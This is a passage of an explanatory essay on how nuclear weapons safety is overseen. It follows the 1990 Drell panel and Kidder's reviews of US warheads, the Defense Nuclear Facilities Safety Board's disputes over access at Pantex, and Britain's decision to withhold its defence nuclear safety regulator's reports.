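To test that judgement, it proposed a "red team" for each weapon in the stockpile or under development. Each team would look for dangers that the designers had missed. Sandia would search for technical defects, Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs, and the Defense Nuclear Agency would examine how the services handled the weapons. No member could belong to the weapon's development team. The red team could take unresolved disputes to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary,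 to the two Secretaries.

Two groups already reviewed weapon safety, but the service that used the weapon always chaired them, and most of their members reported to that service. The panel thought this created a conflict of interest for people who depended on the service for their careers. It similarly objected to the rule that an active officer had to chair the council's safety committee. The chairman in 1990 was a one-star admiral, and some members outranked him.

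The panel also proposed a small advisory committee of senior civilians and retired officers, reporting directly to the two Secretaries. It would review the annual safety reports to the president and help brief Congress each year. The panel modelled the committee on Britain's Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee, as the defence minister Alan Clark confirmed in an answer recorded in Hansard.

### The Trident II and the W88

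The panel's hardest case was the Navy's newest missile, the Trident II, which carried up to eight W88 warheads. To fit a long-range missile into a submarine, its designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor. The motor used a propellant that can detonate, and the warheads contained conventional high explosive. The panel worried about the following sequence:

1. An accident while the crew is handling or loading the missile detonates the third-stage motor.
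2. Fragments of the motor strike the sides of the warheads at several points.
3. The impacts detonate the high explosive in a warhead, which scatters plutonium and might also produce a nuclear yield.

The fragments could set off the explosive at several points, so one-point safety does not rule out a nuclear yield here. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need to know the chance that an accident detonates the motor and the chance that the fragments then detonate a warhead. The panel did not have good enough data to calculate either.

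The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 to get more range. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy of conventional explosive per pound, so a safer warhead would have been bigger and heavier. The Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller yields, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Changing only the third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4%. At the time, officials considered the safety benefit insignificant because submarine missiles are handled in isolated places and are not carried on aircraft.

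The panel asked for a national policy review of whether to continue with the missile or redesign it, and said the review needed better data on "how well, or whether" the W88 met modern standards. It did not say that the W88 was unsafe. The panel also pointed out that the Navy could take a much cheaper precaution by attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that a loading accident of this kind could not involve them.

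### What a reader could not check

The panel kept secret both the weapon-by-weapon assessment in Section V and Appendix B. The appendix contained excerpts from earlier safety reviews, including the Clark group's specific concerns and a 1979 Pentagon letter that set the policy of giving new weapons priority over improvements to old ones.

The public could therefore read that some warheads were more likely to detonate than experts had believed, but not which ones or by how much. They also could not compare the old warnings with what officials had done about them. The panel kept its detailed analysis of the W88 secret too, although the public text explains the danger well enough for readers to follow the argument.

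Kidder filled some of these gaps without revealing design secrets. His report of July 1991 grades nearly every American warhead from A to D on its safety features. The W69 on the SRAM got a D, the new W88 a C, and the warhead of the land-based MX missile an A. The grades do not measure how likely a weapon is to detonate in a given accident. In his earlier and shorter *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder also named three artillery shells that did not fully meet nuclear safety requirements. He believed that the government had since made them safe by other means. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel took these shells to be the problem that the panel had only hinted at.

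### Kidder and the case for testing

"CTB" stands for comprehensive test ban, a treaty to end all nuclear explosions. Von Hippel, who plainly hoped for such a treaty, describes how the main argument against it changed. From about 1961, opponents said the Soviet Union could hide its tests. From 1978 they said weapons would become unreliable without testing, and in 1990 the laboratories began to stress safety.

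Members of Congress who had to judge the second argument could not examine the test records, and most of the people who could worked for laboratories that wanted to continue testing. In 1987 Aspin and others therefore asked Livermore for a report by Kidder. According to *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh 1993), a study written at Argonne National Laboratory for the Navy, Kidder concluded that the existing stockpile deserved a high degree of confidence and that the government could rebuild its warheads without testing them again. He also reviewed the 14 designs that had run into trouble since 1958, which the laboratories' supporters often cited, and found that they had little if any bearing on the 1987 stockpile.

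Livermore had agreed to make Kidder available only if Congress also received a second report, by three of his colleagues. This condition was reasonable because it gave Congress the laboratory's answer along with the criticism, but it also shows that Kidder needed his employer's consent to do the work. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, the second report reviewed the reasons for continued testing exhaustively but mentioned no unresolved safety problem in the weapons then in service. If so, the laboratory's 1987 case for testing omitted what became its leading argument three years later. The group was campaigning against new warhead designs, but the omission it described fits von Hippel's account.

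In December 1990, the Energy Department concluded that it could probably rebuild most existing weapons, but would need nuclear tests to "certify" their performance. Marsh explains that certifying a weapon means specifying its yield to within a small range. This was a stricter requirement than Kidder's, which was that a rebuilt weapon work reliably. The department also assumed that nobody would rebuild an old design without adding modern safety features, which made the task harder.

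In July 1990 the president's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that recent revelations about warhead safety "underscore the importance of testing". Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Kidder for a quick opinion, and in November Kennedy, Fascell and three others asked him for a full study. They wanted him to have the same briefing materials as the Drell panel, and called his report an independent "peer review" of the panel's conclusions. They also invited the laboratory's staff to comment.

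Kidder separated two uses of testing that Scowcroft had combined, one of which is finding faults. Kidder wrote that safety faults are generally present in a design from the start, and that ageing mainly affects whether a weapon works. Designers could check one-point safety with explosions so small that almost any treaty limit would allow them. Los Alamos carried out 35 such experiments during the 1958–1961 test moratorium, and the largest released nuclear energy equal to less than half a pound of high explosive.

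The other use is to correct faults, and here Kidder agreed that some full tests would be necessary. Putting insensitive explosive into an old warhead amounts to a new design, for which he allowed six tests on average. Adding a fire-resistant pit to a warhead that already had insensitive explosive would take about three. His totals depended heavily on which weapons the government intended to keep:

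- Under the existing retirement schedule, 13 types in the 1995 stockpile would lack insensitive explosive, which meant 13 × 6 = 78 tests, or about 80. Another seven types would lack only fire-resistant pits, which added 7 × 3 = 21 and brought the total to about 100.
- If the government retired old weapons faster, only three types would lack insensitive explosive, and upgrading them would take 3 × 6 = 18 tests, or about 20.
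- If the government also replaced two of those three with safer warheads that already existed or were in development, about 10 tests would be enough.

Someone who wanted every safety feature in every weapon could cite Kidder's figures to argue for a hundred tests. Kidder himself recommended the plan that needed 10 to 20. After President Bush cut the arsenal in September 1991, he narrowed that estimate to 11 to 13. Kidder called his figures rough, but he showed how he had reached them, so readers could see how changing an assumption would change the total.

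### The same evidence, different advice

The table sets out what each review advised and what the government did.

| Subject | Drell panel | Kidder | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Gave no number | 10 to 20, later 11 to 13 | A 1992 law allowed up to 15 before a ban in 1996 |
| W88 on the Trident II | Review whether to redesign | Agreed that it needed a thorough review | The Navy changed the loading procedure and kept the warhead |
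| W76 on the older Trident I | Gave it little attention | Same danger as the W88, and far more of them | The Defense Department left the warhead unchanged |
| Fire-resistant pits | Put them in all bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft | Keep the weapons off aircraft in peacetime | The Air Force declined the pits, and Bush took the bombers off alert |
| Keeping plutonium apart from the explosive until arming | Study such designs aggressively | Doubted them after 15 years of study without a practical result | None had entered service by 1995 |

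The panel's report did not discuss a test ban. In a table, Marsh lists the panel's safety improvements as precluding one for the foreseeable future, but explains in the text that this was how many people interpreted the report. Von Hippel found little disagreement between the two reviews about the dangers in the stockpile. He thought they differed partly because Congress had asked them different questions, and partly because Kidder saw a test ban as an important goal, while the panel seemed more worried about how the public would react to a plutonium accident.

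Kidder and the panel disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to judge the W88's safety. In 1990 Kidder wrote that the W88 would be safer with insensitive explosive, but that tests so far suggested it did not need the change to meet current requirements. In its secret annex, which Marsh quotes, the panel found "serious gaps in the data" needed to assess the risk. In 1991 Kidder agreed that the missile needed a thorough examination. Outsiders could see that the experts differed, but could not judge who was right without the test results.

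Drell later moved closer to Kidder's position. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, by 1995 he and Bob Peurifoy, a veteran Sandia engineer, had written that the government should not alter nuclear components it could no longer test. They thought stronger limits on the spread of nuclear weapons would do more for safety than further improvements to part of the American force. If the Tridents still seemed too dangerous, the Navy could put blast shielding around the third-stage motor or change its propellant, neither of which required a nuclear test.

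Access to the secrets therefore lets cleared experts establish which warheads have which features and whether a calculation is sound, but it gives them no special authority on how much range the Navy should give up to reduce a small risk, or how much a test ban is worth. Ordinary citizens and their representatives can weigh those choices too, if the reviewers explain the consequences clearly.

### What the government did about the missiles

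The Navy quickly adopted the cheapest measure. By July 1991 its crews were attaching the warheads only after loading a Trident II into its launch tube, and Marsh judged that this had removed most of the safety concerns about the W88. A loading accident was a real danger. In September 1990 a segment of a Titan 4 rocket motor fell 100 feet at an Air Force base and caught fire, though no nuclear weapon was nearby.

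The government declined to redesign the missile. In March 1992 Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, told the Senate that his department, the services and the Energy Department had evaluated every nuclear ballistic missile. They had found that there was "not now sufficient evidence to warrant our changing either warheads or propellants". Barker reversed the panel's burden of proof by asking critics to show that the missiles were dangerous enough to change. The evaluation may well have contained good evidence of safety, but he did not say so in his statement.

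Two other officials gave different reasons the following year. John Deutch of the Defense Department said that insensitive explosive in the W88 would not be worth more than $3 billion. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, said there would be "no gain in safety". Deutch's argument is easier to defend, because Kidder had said the change would clearly make the missile safer.

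The Los Alamos Study Group supports Deutch's view with an estimate by von Hippel and his colleague Steve Fetter. In their worst case, the explosive in ten warheads detonates at a submarine base upwind of Seattle and eventually causes about 1,000 cancer deaths. They assumed for the sake of argument a 0.1% annual chance of such an accident, which gives one expected death a year, and found that insensitive explosive would cost about $100 million for each death it prevented. Cancer screening cost less than a hundredth as much per life saved. The comparison is persuasive if the true risk is near 0.1%, but nobody had measured that risk, which is why the panel had asked for data.

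The Air Force gave a similar reply about fire-resistant pits in August 1991, arguing that the extra handling, transport and manufacturing needed to install them would add more risk than the pits would remove. Bush soon made much of the dispute irrelevant by ordering the weapons off the alert bombers and into storage. His cuts included almost everything Kidder had proposed to make the stockpile safer, except a peacetime ban on moving warheads by air. The government also retired most of the weapons without modern electrical safety, so it met one of the panel's main goals largely by shrinking the stockpile.

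What happened to the red teams and the advisory committee is harder to trace. Kidder had left organisational questions to the panel, and the Los Alamos Study Group's account of the aftermath also concentrates on warheads and handling. An outsider could learn from congressional testimony that the Navy had changed its loading procedure, but would have found it much harder to learn whether anyone had a new duty to challenge the designers.

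Kidder's work had a more direct effect on the law. According to Marsh, Kidder's reports and testimony were the technical basis for the Hatfield amendment of 1992, which stopped testing for nine months. The amendment then allowed up to 15 safety tests before October 1996, when testing would be banned unless another country tested after that date. It allowed these tests only for adding safety features to warheads that would remain in the active stockpile. The services did not want the upgrades, so the laboratories could lawfully test little for this purpose, and President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993.

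### Why people could believe the reviews

The choice of reviewers made the two reviews more credible in different ways. Foster had run a weapons laboratory, so officials could hardly dismiss the panel as hostile or ignorant. Kidder was criticising his own employer's position, which usually has personal consequences. But the members of Congress who chose him in 1990 mostly wanted a test ban, and they already knew from 1987 that he thought one was feasible. That would have been a serious weakness if he had published only a conclusion, but his arithmetic and the invitation to his colleagues to reply made it less serious.

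Who commissioned the review mattered at least as much. The Clark and Moe reviews had given similar warnings, but to the executive branch. The Drell panel worked for a congressional committee that published its report and could question officials about it, so neither department could quietly shelve it. Congress also had to secure access in advance, because otherwise reviewers would see only what programme officials chose to show them. In their letters, Aspin asked for studies still in progress, and Kennedy asked for access to the laboratory's staff, databases and test records.

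Because the reviews could be published, other people could use them. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, printed in an academic journal, included long extracts from Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) and Kidder's short assessment, so readers could compare the two. Kidder's reports carried a notice that the views were his own and not Livermore's.

Marsh's study is less useful to an outsider on a central question, whether the United States can keep its weapons reliable without testing. It states that the country can do so indefinitely, and that designers have predicted yields remarkably well. In the public version, the pages that assess those predictions contain only the words "Classified Section", with even the footnotes removed.

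## Resident safety inspectors at the Pantex weapons plant

Unlike the Drell panel and Kidder, who were one-off reviewers, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is permanent. Congress created it in September 1988 because of growing concern about how well the Energy Department protected the public and its workers at nuclear weapons sites, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). One of these sites is the Pantex Plant in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians assemble, take apart and refurbish American nuclear weapons.

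### What the Board can and cannot do

The law, reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), provides for a board of five civilian experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same political party. None may work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them.

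The Board's job is to help protect the public and workers at the department's defence nuclear facilities. It reviews safety standards and how the sites apply them, examines the designs of new facilities, and investigates practices that may endanger people. The law excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" and the transport of nuclear explosives from its remit. The Board therefore oversees the assembly and disassembly of weapons at Pantex, but not their original design or their safety in military service. For example, its remit covers the risk that a technician at Pantex might send a stray current into a bomb while testing it, but not the poor design of a strong link. The law still entitles the Board to any weapon information in the department that it needs for its work.

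The Board can issue subpoenas, station its own staff at any of the facilities, and set reporting requirements that bind the Energy Secretary, even for classified information. It cannot order a site to change or stop anything. Its strongest tool is the formal recommendation, which works as follows:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft with its supporting data, at least 30 days before the final version.
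2. The Board publishes the final version, and anyone may comment within 30 days.
3. The Secretary has 45 days from publication, or up to 90 with an extension, to accept or reject the recommendation in whole or in part. The Secretary must publish the reply.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board reaffirms or revises it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
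5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department writes an implementation plan, normally within 90 days. It must complete the plan within a year or tell Congress why it has not.

The published versions omit classified information and certain unclassified nuclear information that the Secretary controls. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the president makes the decision.

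In the 1970s, officials could respond to Sandia's warnings by asking for more studies. The Secretary of Energy can now refuse a formal recommendation, but must do so publicly and by a deadline.

### What inspectors can publish

Resident inspectors are Board employees who work at a weapons site. In a letter about a government shutdown, DNFSB (2026) describes them as "excepted" staff, who keep working when Congress has not funded the government. They and their colleagues rely heavily on the access a site gives them, including to its documents, meetings and databases. In a 29 April 2026 letter to the Energy Secretary, DNFSB (2026) wrote that the department and its contractors had granted such access "without hesitation" for more than three decades.

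The staff also publish regular reports on the sites. A typical one is DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), by the engineer responsible for that site. On 15 April, Board staff met a local advisory board. The next day they walked through the site's facilities and met the field office's lawyer to discuss "a recent trend" of refusing them information.

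None of this reveals anything about a weapon. But the report is dated 15 May, so the staff took only about a month to record that the site was withholding information from its inspectors. By contrast, outsiders waited 52 years for an official's account of what had gone wrong at Goldsboro.

The Board can also publish criticism of work on the weapons themselves. In October 2025 it finished investigating Pantex workers' complaints about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe while technicians work on them. It published a version of its report, which identified 19 opportunities to improve safety. The Board can explain weaknesses in how a plant makes, buys and installs safety components without revealing how the components work.

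### Recommendation 2019-1

The department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, requires the operator of a hazardous facility to work out what could go wrong and set controls against it. The documents that record this analysis are called the safety basis. At Pantex, one possible accident is a technician tripping and falling onto a partly dismantled weapon, and the control might be a stand that shields the weapon.

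In *Recommendation 2019-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2019), the DNFSB concluded that some accident scenarios at the Pantex Plant lacked adequate controls and that the plant was not properly applying the safety rule 10 CFR 830. The Board had examined the controls for work on nuclear explosives and the processes meant to keep those controls adequate. It sent the recommendation to the Secretary on 20 February 2019 and published it in the Federal Register on 19 March, with the figures on its own website.

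If a scenario was uncontrolled, the plant could not show that the work was safe, and the Drell panel's rule put the burden of proof on the plant. This does not mean that an accident was imminent. Technicians may have been taking sensible precautions that nobody had written into the safety basis.

The department accepted the recommendation on 16 April and published Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-1 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, inviting comments on its reply as well. Its implementation plan followed in July. In the covering letter, NNSA (2019) promised "a pragmatic approach" to each of the Board's five sub-recommendations. (The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA, is the semi-autonomous part of the department that runs the weapons programme.)

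The Board was not satisfied with the department's plan and wrote to the Secretary on 22 August that it evaluates such plans to make sure the department has fully understood the recommendation (DNFSB, 2019). According to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019), the department then had until late September to accept or reject the recommendation, although it had officially accepted it in April. The deadline matches the 30 days that the law allows for a final decision after a rejection, so the Board was probably treating the plan as a partial rejection.

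The department issued a revised plan in June 2020, nearly sixteen months after the recommendation. The cover of the Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2019-1* (2020) records the checks made before its release. A reviewer at Pantex certified on 5 May that it contained no classified or controlled nuclear information, with a note that this was not permission to publish. A classification officer gave that permission on 10 June. These checks took weeks, whereas outsiders waited decades for the histories by Brodie and Stevens.

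Outsiders can less easily tell whether every scenario now has an adequate control. The Board's undated web page, *Pantex Uncontrolled Hazard Scenarios and 10 CFR 830 Implementation*, lists the recommendation as open, but its timeline stops in September 2020. In July 2026 the Board complained to Congress about overdue work on a different recommendation and did not mention this one. The omission suggests the department was not behind on its Pantex commitments, but it is weak evidence that the hazards are gone.

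### Order 140.1

In May 2018, nine months before the Pantex recommendation, the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board. According to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*, the order sharply limited the Board's access to the contractors that operate the sites.

The Board questioned department officials about the order at a public hearing that August. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Board staff described difficulties since May in getting information, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility. The officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety. The deputy energy secretary's assurances about access did not convince the Board.

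The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later largely agreed with the Board. According to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*, the GAO found that parts of the order were inconsistent with the law and with long-standing practice, and that some of the restrictions on access had no legal basis.

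Congress had already changed the law in December 2019 so that the Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. Any refusal of a written request must also be in writing, and both the Board and the Secretary must report such refusals to Congress every six months. Congress also barred the Board from publishing legally protected information, "including deliberative process information", which covers officials' internal discussions before a decision.

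The department replaced the order in June 2020, about two years after issuing it. Congress then told the two bodies to write a memorandum of understanding, which they signed in February 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reports that the department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

### The memorandum of March 2026

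On 10 March 2026, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson, whose overview of the Board came out the following month, sent new instructions to the department's field office managers. Staff who thought a request might exceed the Board's legal authority, or who were unsure, were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers.

McConnell and Sosson gave several reasons. The Board advises the department but does not regulate it, and the Secretary remains responsible for the safety and security of the sites. Field offices had complained that Board staff were asking for more than the law allowed. The president and the Secretary also need to deliberate in private. These concerns are reasonable because officials may write less candidly if another agency reads every draft, and some buildings at a weapons site have nothing to do with nuclear material.

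The Board replied in its April letter, to which it attached the memorandum. The table sets out their main disagreements.

| Subject | The department's position | The Board's position |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board may see | The Secretary can refuse requests outside the Board's jurisdiction | The law grants access to whatever "the Board considers necessary" |
| Draft safety standards | The Board may examine only standards now in force | Congress confirmed the Board's access to deliberative information |
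| Information about weapons | Weapon safety is outside the Board's functions | The law still grants access to weapon information that the Board needs |

The Board has the better argument on weapon information, because McConnell and Sosson cited the exclusion but left out the sentence that follows it. On drafts, the department can point out that the law defines the Board's review in terms of "applicable" orders and regulations. But Congress would have had little reason to forbid the Board to publish deliberative information if it never meant the Board to receive any. The disagreement over who decides the Board's jurisdiction matters most. If the Secretary alone could decide, the Board could inspect only what the department agreed to show it.

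The memorandum soon affected the Board's work at Pantex. The Board's staff were reviewing the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives, since a faulty tester could send electrical energy into a weapon. They had asked NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia for 33 documents. NNSA took part in two rounds of discussions in January and February, but on 11 March it paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not given an answer by 10 July.

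The testers are a harder case for the Board than most because they also confirm that certain safety components inside the weapons work, which comes close to the excluded subject of weapon safety. But Pantex relies on both the testers and those components in its own safety basis, so a fault in either could endanger workers there.

NNSA also permanently exempted two Pantex projects from the safety basis requirements of 10 CFR 830, the rule at issue in Recommendation 2019-1. When the Board's staff asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, NNSA refused, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The exemptions may be well founded, but the Board could not check the reasoning.

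In January, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the Secretary had not formally refused anything in the second half of 2025, although some replies were late. In its next report, on 10 July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The Secretary had not replied to the April letter.

### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), it had only two from January 2025: acting chairman Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. The law allows the chair to issue recommendations for up to a year after the Board loses its quorum, if another member agrees. Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, which left no other member to agree to Lee's recommendations, and the one-year period ended in January 2026.

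Congress had contributed to this problem. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which also strengthened the Board's access, stopped most members from staying on after their terms. The law makes an exception for a member whose departure would leave the Board without a quorum, but it did not help Summers because the Board had already lost its quorum.

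The Board has lost the power to make the Secretary answer in public by a deadline, and it cannot issue another recommendation like 2019-1 until it has at least two more members. The Spokesman-Review quoted the GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum, the Board could "essentially" offer only nonbinding advice, but the Board's recommendations never bound the Secretary to act.

Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor. Some department officials still attributed the missing replies to the lack of a quorum. The Board answered that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The officials' argument has some basis, since the law refers to what "the Board" considers necessary and one member is not a quorum. But most of the disputed requests came from staff, who had made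 such requests for decades, and McConnell and Sosson did not mention the quorum in their memorandum.

The Board still had only one member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published by the campaigning site nuclear-news. The site blamed both Democratic and Republican administrations for the vacancies, and the department's restrictions for leaving the public uninformed. The Board had itself stopped publishing many of its routine site reports the month before, "for now at least", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

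The half-yearly reports to Congress became more important as a result. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) told Nevada readers, based on the July report, that the Board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases for the site in their state.

The Board had also told Congress in July that the department was revising many safety directives and regulations without showing it the drafts. On 13 August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others, to put more weight on performance and less on following procedures. In a letter of 20 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to find out which outside groups, including independent oversight bodies, the department had consulted.

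## The British regulator's reports, published and then withheld

In July 2026 the American Board stopped publishing many of its routine site reports. Britain's Ministry of Defence had gone further in 2017, when it stopped releasing its nuclear safety regulator's annual reports altogether. It had already released ten years of them, so outsiders can see what the regulator wrote when the public was going to read it, and can check the ministry's reasons for stopping against that record.

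The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator covers the reactors in Britain's nuclear submarines and the work on its nuclear weapons. The Information Commissioner's Office explains in its *Decision notice* (2018) that the Ministry of Defence has specific exemptions from statute for these activities. The civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, is independent of the ministry, but the defence regulator is part of it. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which the Defence Secretary has chartered to check independently whether the ministry's activities follow his safety policy. The regulator therefore reports to the same minister who is responsible for the submarines.

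### Ten years of reports

The ministry began releasing the reports after a long dispute under freedom of information law. The first covered 2005 and the last 2014-15. *MoD keeps Trident’s official safety assessments secret*, an article by the Scottish investigative news site The Ferret, counts 86 times that the regulator flagged a "regulatory risk". The regulator gave 13 of these flags high priority, 50 medium and 23 low. The total overstates the number of separate problems because the regulator flagged some repeatedly.

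One such problem was a growing shortage of suitably qualified and experienced nuclear engineers, which the regulator often rated a high risk. In its report for 2014-15 it called the lack of skilled staff "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety". It also wrote that ageing submarines needed attention to keep their safety performance adequate. In 2006 the regulator had warned that tired crews could cause hazards when moving warheads by road, and in 2007 it had listed 11 potentially significant risks at military nuclear sites.

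An outsider could see from the published reports what worried the regulator and, by comparing one year with the next, whether the ministry had dealt with it. A staff shortage that lasts for years, for example, is evidence of how well the ministry runs the programme, and a reader needs no knowledge of weapon design to understand it. An outsider could not, however, have used the reports to estimate the chance of an accident.

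The ministry had also released the regulator's annual safety ratings. In July 2018 Fabian Hamilton, a Labour defence spokesman, asked for the ratings for the three years since 2014-15. The defence minister Guto Bebb confirmed that the unpublished reports contained them but refused to disclose the ratings. He added that secrecy did not prevent independent assessment of the programme.

In late 2019, the ministry released four pages of the 2015-16 report, shortly before a tribunal hearing about the rest. According to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*, the regulator had written that it had enough resources for only "the majority of identified essential tasks". It depended on seconded staff and was deferring a growing volume of work. When Bebb offered independent assessment as a reassurance, the ministry was withholding the regulator's admission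 that it could not finish all its essential work. The regulator may have recruited more people by 2018, but outsiders could not find out.

### The ministry's reasons

Peter Burt, a researcher and anti-nuclear campaigner, asked for the 2015-16 report on 23 September 2017. Two days later Julian Kelly, the Ministry of Defence's director general for nuclear matters, sent a secret submission to the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon. The ministry released the submission more than five years later, with much of the text removed (Ministry of Defence, 2023).

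Kelly gave two main reasons for withholding the report. The first was candour: regulators would advise ministers more frankly if they did not have to consider how the public might read their advice. The second was what officials call the mosaic effect, in which an adversary combines individually harmless pieces of information into a picture that is not harmless. Kelly wrote that even "arguably unclassified" information could help in this way. (The Ferret later misquoted the phrase as "unarguably unclassified", which makes the policy sound more extreme than it was.)

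The officials also worried that "members of the public or Parliament" might misinterpret the reports without the full picture, and that this could damage the credibility of the nuclear deterrent. The fear has some basis, since partly censored documents did mislead journalists about the Thule accident. But the ministry could have reduced that risk by releasing more context, and Parliament is supposed to oversee the programme.

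The ministry's submission proposes withholding the regulator's evidence and also contains statements for public use, including "Nuclear safety has not been compromised." That claim may have been true, but the public would be unable to verify it without the evidence.

Burt challenged the refusal before the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, and then before a tribunal, with very different results for the ministry's two arguments.

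| Stage | Candour | National security and the mosaic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's refusal, November 2017 | Claimed for the whole report | Claimed for parts of the report |
| Information Commissioner, December 2018 | Rejected | Accepted for those parts, by a narrow margin |
| Ministry's appeal, February 2019 | Dropped | Extended to everything not already public |
| Tribunal ruling, made public July 2021 | No longer at issue | Accepted |

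### Did publication make the regulator less candid?

The ministry's candour argument relied on an exemption that applies if, in a minister's "reasonable opinion", disclosure would inhibit frank advice. The Commissioner treats an opinion as reasonable unless no reasonable person in the minister's position could hold it. Although this test favoured the ministry, Fallon's opinion failed it.

The Information Commissioner's Office gave most weight to the fact that the ministry had released earlier reports with few or no redactions, and the regulator's later reports did not appear any less frank. Other regulators had also disclosed documents critical of the ministry and showed no sign of holding back afterwards. The Commissioner added that the defence regulator would damage its own credibility if it softened its reports because the public might read them. It could also rely on other exemptions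 to protect sensitive passages.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Nobody can compare the released reports with what the regulator would have written in secret, and it might have been cautious from the start. But publication does not seem to have made it gradually more timid, because in its tenth report it named the principal threat to nuclear safety. In the next report, which it probably also expected the ministry to release, it admitted that it could not complete its own essential tasks.

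Burt argued that publicity could even strengthen a regulator, because public support helps it resist operators who want softer treatment. The ministry's officials had also written, in their draft list of arguments for release, that public scrutiny might improve the quality of advice. The ministry abandoned the candour argument when it appealed.

### The mosaic argument

The mosaic argument is sound in principle. If the regulator wrote that a type of submarine reactor needed an unplanned inspection in dock, that alone would not reveal where any submarine was. But Britain has only four submarines armed with Trident missiles and tries to keep at least one on patrol at all times. Campaigners watch them come and go at Faslane, their base in western Scotland. An adversary could combine the regulator's sentence with those sightings to estimate how close the navy was to a gap in its patrols.

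The difficulty is knowing where to stop, because almost any fact might help someone complete a picture. In his *Skeleton Legal Arguments* (Burt, 2019), Burt proposed three tests, which he took from the legal scholar David Pozen:

- **Support:** how good is the evidence behind the claim?
- **Specificity:** does the claim identify particular passages and the particular harm that each would cause?
- **Plausibility:** has the government shown convincingly that the harm would occur?

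Burt also cited the Commissioner's own guidance that general mosaic arguments carry little weight. Under that guidance, an authority should identify the public information an adversary would combine with the withheld passages and explain what additional harm would result.

In 2018 the Commissioner accepted the mosaic claim after reading the report and the ministry's confidential submissions. The law required a real possibility of harm to national security, but the harm did not have to be direct or immediate. She found that the disputed passages could "plausibly" undermine the deterrent. She put some of her reasons in a confidential annex that only the ministry received, so Burt could not read all her reasons for ruling against him.

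In the West Loch case, proper classification was enough to excuse the US Navy from publishing a statement. Under British law the Commissioner also had to weigh the public interest in disclosure. She thought there was a very strong case for releasing the passages if they revealed safety problems, and an equally strong one if they did not, because people need to see the regulator's findings before they can trust the ministry's statements. She nevertheless decided "by a relatively narrow margin" that the ministry could withhold the passages, and ordered it to release the rest of the report.

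Burt had argued that the report could damage the deterrent's credibility only if it showed that the ministry could not operate its submarines safely, in which case the public most needed to know. This is a good answer to the ministry's worry about credibility, but not to the mosaic argument, because a reassuring report could still contain a technical detail that would help an adversary.

### The tribunal's ruling

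Both sides appealed. The ministry now claimed that everything in the report not already public was exempt on security or defence grounds. Burt accused it of bad faith for changing its case so late. The ministry had earlier applied these exemptions to only parts of the report, and it extended them after losing the argument that had covered the whole report, though its lawyers may simply have reconsidered.

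The ministry also withheld some passages, saying the same information was already available in the report for 2014-15. Burt replied that it should then be able to point to the matching sentences, and that it had not done so.

Vanessa Nicholls, who was by then in charge of nuclear matters at the ministry, told the tribunal that knowing a regulator existed could reassure the public. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, answered that this met the public interest only to a limited extent. She asked how Parliament could hold the Defence Secretary to account without knowing what the regulator thought. Denham accepted that some passages should stay secret, but opposed withholding nearly the whole report and rejected significant parts of the ministry's secret evidence.

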